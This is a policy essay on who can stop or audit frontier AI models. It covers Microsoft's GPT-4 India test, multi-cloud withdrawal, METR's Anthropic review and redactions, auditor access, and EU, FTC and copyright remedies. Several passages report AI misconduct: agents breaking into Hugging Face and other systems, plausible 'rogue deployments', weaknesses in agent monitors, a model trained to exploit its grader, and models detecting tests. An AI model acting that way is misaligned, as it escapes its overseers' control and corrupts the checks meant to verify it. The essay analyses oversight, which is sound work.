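Later reporting supports Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell his board. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. It found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft later confirmed using GPT-4 in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

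That confirmation is the best evidence, even though it is secondhand, because Microsoft had good reason to stand by its denial. The other accounts may all come from the same few people at OpenAI. They also differ on whether OpenAI knew beforehand, but they could still be compatible, since some OpenAI staff could have advised Microsoft against the test without the safety board hearing about it.

On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that its chatbot, Sydney, had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed", according to Fortune (2023). The complaint fits the story but doesn't confirm it. Microsoft has said that it began testing a chatbot called Sydney in India in late 2020, with older models, so he may have been using one of those.

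Microsoft therefore probably tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public without the joint board's approval. None of these accounts describes serious harm. But Microsoft had the model, the servers and the users, so the board's review could work only if Microsoft chose to submit to it.

OpenAI's own leaders have faced similar accusations. Altman told OpenAI's board that the joint committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, but board member Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Taking away Microsoft's copy would not have prevented either incident.

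### Who at OpenAI can halt a release

Since October 2025 OpenAI has been a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to pursue a social mission alongside profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it (Mohamed, 2025, *Ahead of AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI Redefine Their Partnership*), and can appoint and remove its directors. An internal Safety Advisory Group receives a scorecard of a new model's risks and advises OpenAI's leaders, according to Sun Journal, but the leaders make the decision.

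Under OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. At the time of the restructuring, every other Foundation director sat on both boards, so the Foundation was less independent of the company than the structure suggests.

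The committee oversees OpenAI and the companies OpenAI controls, which do not include Microsoft. It could stop OpenAI from giving Microsoft a new model, unless the license entitles Microsoft to receive it. Neither company's announcements describe any power for the committee to switch off a copy that Microsoft already has.

This gap could extend to models that OpenAI never releases. The October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights to models meant for internal use, at least until 2030 or verified AGI. Microsoft may never have received the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, but if it had, OpenAI shutting down the model would not have affected Microsoft's copy.

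The committee also needs accurate information from the company it oversees. Natasha McCauley, who was on OpenAI's board until November 2023, testified that the board's members had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reports. If Altman did keep the India test from the board, it had no chance to object.

Microsoft's rights may weaken the authority of even a well-informed board. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, after Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees and hundreds said they would accept. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to fire Altman and then to bring him back, testified that he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

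Microsoft could make that offer credibly because it had the computers and the licence to carry on the work. "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," Nadella told a magazine. He testified that he had been trying to reassure customers, according to The American Bazaar. The board had fired Altman because it did not trust him, not to halt a particular model. But Microsoft still has the licence, so a safety committee that blocked a very profitable model could face the same threat.

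### What the cloud companies hold

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for AI models, Amazon copies each developer's model into accounts that Amazon runs. The developer can't access these accounts or see customers' prompts there. Amazon therefore holds the Claude models it serves this way. Google also runs Claude as a managed service on its own cloud.

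Microsoft made a different arrangement with Anthropic when it added Claude to its Foundry service in November 2025. According to Anthropic's documentation, the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, while Microsoft provided access and billing. Foundry looks much like Bedrock to a customer, but Anthropic could stop the model on Foundry without Microsoft's help, whereas on Bedrock it would need Amazon to act. Either cloud company could cut off its own customers.

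Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google are private, so it is unclear how quickly either company would have to withdraw a model at Anthropic's request. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 took only hours, but it followed a government order. A cloud company might respond more slowly if Anthropic merely had doubts about a model that many customers were paying for.

Amazon would probably have a weaker case for refusing than Microsoft would with an OpenAI model. A cloud company normally serves a model on its developer's behalf, but Microsoft has a long-term licence to build its own products from OpenAI's technology and could argue that it has already paid for the right to continue.

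OpenAI's models are also spreading to more clouds. OpenAI had arranged to run its services partly on Google's cloud. In February 2026, Amazon became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, and planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The April amendment then allowed OpenAI to offer all its products on any cloud.

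### Stopping a model sold in three places

Suppose OpenAI sells a model through its own service, Azure and Amazon's cloud, with each company running its own copy. After the launch, OpenAI finds a danger serious enough that the model should stop running everywhere. The following people would have to act:

- OpenAI's executives, or the directors above them, decide to withdraw the model, and its engineers shut it down in ChatGPT and the API.
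- Microsoft's Azure staff disable it for cloud customers.
- Microsoft's product teams remove it from Copilot and other products, along with any version they have fine-tuned.
- Amazon disables it on its cloud.
- Any government agency or contractor with a copy on an isolated military network shuts that copy down.

The businesses that built apps on the model don't have to do anything, because their requests stop getting answers. To keep the model from being run again, every holder must also lock or delete its stored copies, including backups. Three companies have to do this even if no government has a copy.

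Each additional holder makes a delay more likely. If each company fails to shut down its copy within a day 5% of the time, and three companies hold the model and act independently, at least one copy will still be running after a day about 14% of the time. The real failure rates are unknown, and the companies would not be fully independent. A clear government order would push all of them to act at once, and a disputed warning could make all of them hesitate.

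### Whether a second company makes a model safer

The best argument for involving a second company is that it may notice a danger the developer missed or would prefer to ignore. Amazon noticed such a danger in Fable 5, but its researchers only had to prompt the model, which they could have done without holding the weights.

A company's objections have had less effect when the company it was objecting to had its own copy of the model. OpenAI reportedly advised Microsoft not to run the India test, and Microsoft ran it anyway. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI also urged Microsoft to take more time before launching its GPT-4 chatbot in Bing in early 2023, but Microsoft went ahead.

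Microsoft's investment gave it more influence over OpenAI than an ordinary customer would have, which it could use to demand more testing. But it earns money from OpenAI's models, so it has a reason to oppose withdrawing one. Nadella described Microsoft's say in major decisions as a way to protect sales.

On the evidence so far, having more companies hold a model seems to make it harder to stop while doing little to prevent a bad release. A developer can get most of the benefit of a second opinion by giving outsiders early access and a right to object, without giving them a permanent copy. Extra hosts have other advantages, such as keeping a hospital's software running when one cloud fails, but these don't require each host to decide separately what to release.

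Contracts could reduce the danger by requiring both companies to approve a release and letting either one suspend the model everywhere. Microsoft and OpenAI compete for customers, so each might be tempted to suspend the other's product for commercial reasons. A short time limit on suspensions, with an outside evaluator such as CAISI deciding whether to extend them, would make this kind of abuse harder.

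## METR's review of Anthropic and what outside auditors may see

An outside evaluator with the power to suspend a model would need evidence, most of which belongs to the developer. In 2026 Anthropic showed an unusual amount of such evidence to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next, AI abilities could grow faster than safety teams and regulators can respond, and much of that growth would happen before the public saw a new model.

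METR published the result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on computing power and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The team neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

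### How METR reached its estimate

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how difficulty varies among benchmark tasks and got results from 1.1 to 2.9, most of which fit the data about equally well. When it included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

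Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and no change of pace otherwise. That reading is hard to defend once the unreleased internal models are included.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, which implies that without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

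Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still wait just as long for the training run.

The evidence that Anthropic sped up looks good, but the published part leaves the size of the speedup very uncertain. A factor of 1.1 would hardly matter, while 2.9 would be alarming. METR favors an estimate of about 2, partly because of evidence it could not publish.

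### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR used that right to report that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

The missing material includes key intermediate measurements, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning improvement from better methods rather than more computing power. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this finding, which may be the most important in the assessment.

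Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. The reason is plausible, because a detailed account of which methods had sped up Anthropic's research would help every rival, and anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast should not want rivals to have it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove.

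Some redactions matter less. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR employee Lucas Sato listed what METR had left out, such as some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions.

Midway through the 2026 review, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and work on new abilities. This is arguably worse than a redaction, because a regulator might one day obtain a redacted finding, but METR has no finding here.

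On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, says that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

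Byrne's argument is strong, but Anthropic has some reason for caution. In 2018 another Commons committee made a visiting American businessman hand over internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and then published about 250 pages of them. Anthropic would be relying on the committee to keep any copy it shared confidential. Mowshowitz would like the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would be harder to refuse but would carry a similar risk.

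### METR's criticism of the August risk report

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when AI is a plausible cause. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in this assessment.)

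Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than a doubling. The private version, which METR had read, was less definite. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

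METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

These numbers are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The wording mattered because the policy's threshold is 2, and the public got the more reassuring version. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference. Cotra read METR's November findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

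### What each kind of access can detect

METR found all this in records and interviews, without examining any weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the original case for giving auditors more than a model's answers, which were all that most audits then used, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They called for white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. They also argued that auditors should always state what access they had, because finding no problems means little if the auditor had no way to find them.

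An auditor who sees only a model's answers can still learn a lot. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. The auditor can repeat a question thousands of times and see how the system would behave in practice, with less security risk than stronger access brings. The auditor can show that a model will explain how to make a weapon, but not that it never will, since there are always prompts the auditor did not try.

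A developer can give auditors much more access without handing over the weights. It can share the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, which helps auditors distinguish a firm refusal from one where the model nearly complied. It can let them fine-tune the model through an API to remove its refusals and see how it behaves without them. It can also show them the model's hidden reasoning. In METR's GPT-5 evaluation, the reasoning showed that the model sometimes recognized it was being tested, which is a reason to doubt that its answers reflected its normal behavior.

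White-box access lets an auditor calculate an attack, as researchers did with Vicuna in 2023, instead of guessing one. It also lets the auditor look for things that don't show up in conversation with the model. In an experiment from March 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only API access, failed.

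The training data also held strong clues, so it is hard to say how much of that success came from the weights. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year give a clearer example. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognizing a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. They could not have run this experiment with access only to the model's answers. Still, white-box methods are immature and could miss a hidden trigger of the kind the Pentagon feared.

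Records can reveal problems with the company as well as the model. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no. METR called the report's evidence inadequate but agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a wider study that used internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected live systems.

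Survey records would not reveal a hidden goal, but METR's question in November was about the speed of research, and records were the right thing to request for that. White-box access would not have revealed the miscounted answer. The secrets that hindered publication were Anthropic's methods and measurements, not its weights.

### What European law compels

METR was able to review Anthropic because the company agreed to it. *When AI Builds AI*, a study by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that the public evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

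The EU's AI Act lets regulators examine a model without relying on the developer's goodwill. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand the documents and other information it needs to check whether the provider of a general-purpose model is complying. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That phrase is probably broad enough to cover weights, but the article does not mention them, so a provider could argue that they are excluded.

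Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets it receives, to request only what it strictly needs, and to delete the data when it no longer needs them. The Commission could probably obtain the full METR report, since the speed of AI research is relevant to the risks Anthropic has to manage, but it could not simply publish the report.

The EU's powers to inspect AI models and block their access to the market took effect on August 2, 2026, along with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received them, and *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web,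 2026) identifies Article 91 of the AI Act as the legal basis. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright.

The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which their agents got into other organizations' systems, including Hugging Face's. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office judged these insufficient and asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. This supports compulsory powers, because a company that volunteers documents also chooses which ones to share.

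Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, which suggests that the act could apply before release. The answer matters for audits because METR's most informative evidence was about unreleased models, and a regulator that had to wait for a release would always be examining the previous generation.

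The Commission has so far publicly used only its power to ask for information. It has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, though a spokesman has already mentioned the further power to restrict or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### Redactions and whistleblowers in American law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. They may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that redacts text must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as it can without giving away the secret, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

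These rules cover the documents that SB 53 requires, which do not include METR's assessment. Anthropic could redact the assessment because METR had agreed to allow it. METR's table of what it could and could not discuss comes close to what the statute would have required if it had covered the assessment.

The weakness of SB 53 is that the developer first decides what counts as a trade secret, and nobody routinely checks that decision. California's attorney general can sue over violations, and the five-year rule should ensure that the evidence still exists. But the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect that a redaction was improper, and that reason may be in the redacted text. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the office keeps confidential. A summary would not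 have revealed the difference between the two versions of Anthropic's August report.

Employees can sometimes disclose information that a company has redacted. Under a 2016 federal law, anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, is immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law. The immunity also covers disclosing the secret in a court filing under seal.

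Suppose an Anthropic researcher believed the redacted evidence showed a dangerous rate of progress. The researcher could take the evidence to the California attorney general if they suspected the company had broken SB 53. If they thought the company was acting legally but recklessly, the federal immunity would not apply. It also would not cover giving the evidence to a journalist, or to Byrne's committee, because British members of Parliament are not American officials.

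SB 53 fills part of this gap. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. But it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing such risks, so an engineer on another team might not qualify, and METR's evaluators would not. Both laws also depend on someone inside the company noticing a problem and being willing to risk their career to report it.

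### Whether secrecy and scrutiny conflict

A trade secret survives disclosure to people who are bound to keep it, so developers don't lose a secret with every outside inspection, though they often talk as if they do. METR has reviewed Anthropic's confidential material repeatedly. In its 2025 pilot review, METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report, then obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR found mistakes, and Anthropic's secrets did not become public.

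Secrecy is a much bigger obstacle to letting the public check the result. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written six weeks before METR's assessment came out, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, scientists with no stake in the industry could reach their own views, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators were. An evaluator who publishes only a verdict could be lenient for years before anyone found out.

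Cotra's argument seems right for most safety evidence, such as how a company monitors its agents, and a developer loses little by publishing it. Evidence about acceleration is harder to publish because the details that would prove the danger might also help to spread it. The best solution for that evidence is probably a second confidential reader independent of the company, such as the EU's AI Office or CAISI, with the authority to overrule redactions. METR has sometimes commented on Anthropic's redactions, including those in a report on sabotage risks (METR, 2026), but it cannot reverse them.

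Confidentiality also makes the reviewer's independence more important, because nobody else can check the work. During the 2026 assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, citing METR's small staff, its social ties to AI companies and Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement at any time. The last point is the most serious, because even a large and fully independent METR would have to leave if Anthropic asked it to, whereas the first two are partly problems of money and hiring.

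The record is better than Gyges's answer suggests. In May METR publicly called the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate, and three months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access. METR then contradicted the August report as well. These challenges make METR useful, but it is not a substitute for a regulator.

On October 15, while METR was still working on its assessment, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require redactions.

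If an auditor works on site and never takes the weights or records out of the building, a breach at the auditor exposes much less. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses. But when auditors work on site, the developer owns the machines, can see what they look at, and may be able to steer them away from files it doesn't want them to see. Six people also can't follow everything that happens in a company of Anthropic's size, even with full access.

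The UK's AI Security Institute also has access to leading models. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister confirmed that it still tests them before their release, with developers' voluntary cooperation. The institute can therefore test Anthropic's models early, even though a parliamentary committee can't get a report about them.

Independent researchers, who have no arrangement with any developer, can be sued or banned if their tests break a company's terms. In 2024 hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. The US Justice Department has told its prosecutors since 2022 not to bring anti-hacking charges over good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing or closing an account. It is also unclear whether the policy covers someone testing a chatbot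 for dangerous advice rather than security holes.

A safe harbor written into law would be better than a company's promise, which the company can withdraw. The law would need a way to tell researchers from criminals who claim good faith, and registration or prompt reporting of results would help. It would still protect only people working from outside the company. EU law gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest social media platforms, but the AI Act gives them no such right to data from AI developers. Even with full legal protection, a researcher could have questioned Claude at length without learning that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer.

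## Orders to delete or withdraw a model

An outside auditor can report a problem with a model, but only a regulator or a court can make the owner act on the report. Among American regulators, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has the most experience ordering companies to destroy models. It has issued these orders mainly against companies that misused personal data.

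### The FTC's deletion orders

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, turned face recognition on by default when it launched the feature in 2017. In July 2018 the company began promising to apply the feature only to users who agreed, but it left face recognition on for most users until April 2019. It also used faces from users' photos to develop software that it sold to businesses. In a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum agreed to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" from its users' biometric information.

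A 2019 FTC order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica covered algorithms, but the company was bankrupt by then. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) nonetheless thought the later Everalbum order was the first time the FTC had required a company to delete intellectual property as well as data. According to JOLT Digest, FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum terms an "important course correction". In earlier cases, Google had paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook $5 billion over privacy, and both had kept the algorithms they developed from the data. A large company might be willing to pay a fine if it can keep a valuable model.

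In 2022 the FTC applied the remedy to WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC said they had collected children's information without their parents' permission. The companies had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that the government never alleged that Kurbo had trained an algorithm on the data. The requirement to destroy algorithms may therefore have had no effect.

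The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system flagged innocent customers. A December 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years and required it to delete customers' images and any models derived from them, according to Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid over Facial Recognition*. Rite Aid also had to direct third parties to delete theirs, the FTC said. The FTC could punish Rite Aid for failing to do so, but it could not use the settlement to punish third parties that refused, because they had not signed it.

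The FTC relied mostly on the companies' own statements that they had complied. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to file a compliance report after a year, which the FTC promised to make public (MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*). Everalbum's reporting and compliance duties last twenty years (Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*). Rite Aid must accept independent assessments (EPIC's *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*), but these cover its data security program, not the deletion. An assessor could confirm that a file is gone from a particular server, but nobody can rule out that an engineer kept a copy on a portable drive.

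Everalbum also had little reason to cheat. It had closed the Ever app in 2020, renamed itself Paravision and released a new face recognition model that it said used no data from Ever's users.

The FTC does not appear to have ordered anyone to destroy a large language model, though it opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023. Such an order would be far more drastic than the earlier ones, because the words "in whole or in part", read literally, would require a company to destroy a model trained on trillions of tokens if even one conversation had been collected illegally. A company facing such an order would probably fight it instead of settling, and the FTC might lose. All three of these cases ended in settlements, so no judge had to decide whether the agency can impose the remedy on a company that objects. In 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously cut back the FTC's power to recover money from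 wrongdoers, which suggests that courts may read its other remedies narrowly too.

In December 2024, the joint board of European data protection authorities said that an authority could order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed personal data, if the order was proportionate.

### Whether a model contains copies

Developers probably have no copyright in their models' weights. Other people might have a claim, if the weights contain copies of their work.

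GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs largely word for word in answer to simple requests. OpenAI replied that its models learn patterns from their training data as a whole and do not store particular texts. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics, and that the memorized lyrics were copies even though they existed only as probabilities spread across the weights. A copy need not be directly readable, just as the music on a CD is not readable without a player.

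German law allows people to copy works to analyze them, but the court held that this exception does not cover keeping the lyrics in the finished model. It granted GEMA an injunction and damages and refused OpenAI's request for six months to comply. It did not order OpenAI to destroy the models. OpenAI appealed, so the judgment did not become final.

A week earlier, the English High Court had reached what looks like the opposite result. Getty Images had sued Stability AI for training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it could not show that the training had happened in the UK. It still claimed that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the UK in the form of the model's weights. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible file could count as an article under the rule on importing such copies.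 But she held that a model which has never stored or reproduced the pictures it was trained on is not a copy of them. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal this point to the Court of Appeal.

The judgments are easier to reconcile than they look, because the Munich court had nine sets of lyrics that the model had reproduced, while Getty did not try to prove that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. The first public version of Stable Diffusion was a file of about 4 gigabytes, trained on more than two billion pictures. That leaves less than two bytes for each, too little to store them all, but it did store a few. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested it on 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in its training data and recovered about a hundred of them almost exactly. If an English court were shown one of those, it might well find that the model contained a copy.

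For memorized text, the Munich court's reasoning also seems better than the objection that a model contains only numbers, since every digital file contains only numbers. It is harder to decide how much of a work a model must reproduce, and how easily a user must be able to extract it, before the law should treat the work as "in" the weights.

### Destruction as a copyright remedy

If the Munich court is right, a songwriter may have a stronger copyright claim over a model's weights than the company that trained them. Downloading an open-weight model that contains memorized lyrics would also copy the lyrics, so the songwriter could send Hugging Face a takedown notice like the one Meta sent GitHub in 2023.

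German law lets a copyright owner demand the destruction of unlawful copies in an infringer's possession, unless that would be disproportionate. US law lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies, and of the plates, molds, tapes and "other articles" used to reproduce them. A model that can reproduce a newspaper article on request fits that list well. The *New York Times* relied on the US provision when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets containing its work.

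American judges have disagreed about whether a model can itself be a copy or adaptation of the works it was trained on. In November 2023 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, called it "nonsensical" to treat Meta's LLaMA models as adaptations of the books they were trained on. The following August, William Orrick, a judge in the same district, let artists proceed with a claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of their work. In 2025 the US Copyright Office took a position close to the Munich court's, saying that weights may count as copies to the extent that the model has memorized protected expression.

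Even a court that agreed would not have to order the model destroyed. American judges can choose some other "reasonable disposition", such as requiring the developer to pay for a license. The developer could also filter the model's answers, but the copy would stay in the weights. It could train the model to forget particular works, but researchers have often managed to recover material that a model was supposed to have forgotten. Retraining from the beginning without the disputed works is the only sure method, and it is by far the most expensive. A judge will be reluctant to order it over a few hundred articles in a model that millions of people use.

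In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to the largest settlement so far. It would pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and destroy the pirated files. It did not have to delete any version of Claude, because Judge William Alsup had already ruled that training on the books was fair use and that Anthropic had infringed copyright by keeping a pirated library.

### Withdrawal and recall in European law

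These remedies depend on how a developer made its model, but the EU's AI Act also allows a regulator to act because of what a model might do. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with the act, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. It may also negotiate with the provider first and make the provider's promises binding instead.

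The EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, so readers have to adapt the definitions to models. Withdrawing a system means preventing it from reaching the market. Recalling one means getting it back from the organizations that already have it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. If a model is offered only through an API, the provider can do all of this by shutting off access. If the Commission ordered Mistral to recall an open-weight model, the company could take down its own download page but could not disable copies that others had already downloaded.

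The Commission also cannot send an Article 93 request to the owner of that server, because the article covers only providers. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less. National authorities have some powers over people who use AI systems in dangerous ways, but they would first have to find those people.

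A withdrawal need not affect the weights, so the provider could keep running the model internally and selling it outside Europe. That is a sensible limit on European power, but it makes Article 93 a poor way to deal with a model that is dangerous when used inside the company that built it.

### The duty to be able to shut down

California's legislature tried to address that danger in 2024 by passing SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy and modified version the developer controlled.

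An amendment limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. Supporters of open models had feared that the bill would make a developer responsible for switching off copies that strangers had downloaded, which would have made open release illegal in practice. The amendment removed an impossible duty, but it also let a developer comply by shutting down its own machines while thousands of other copies kept running. The bill partly made up for this by requiring large computing centers to be able to cut off customers who were training or running such models. That would have helped against someone renting hundreds of chips, but not against someone who owned the chips.

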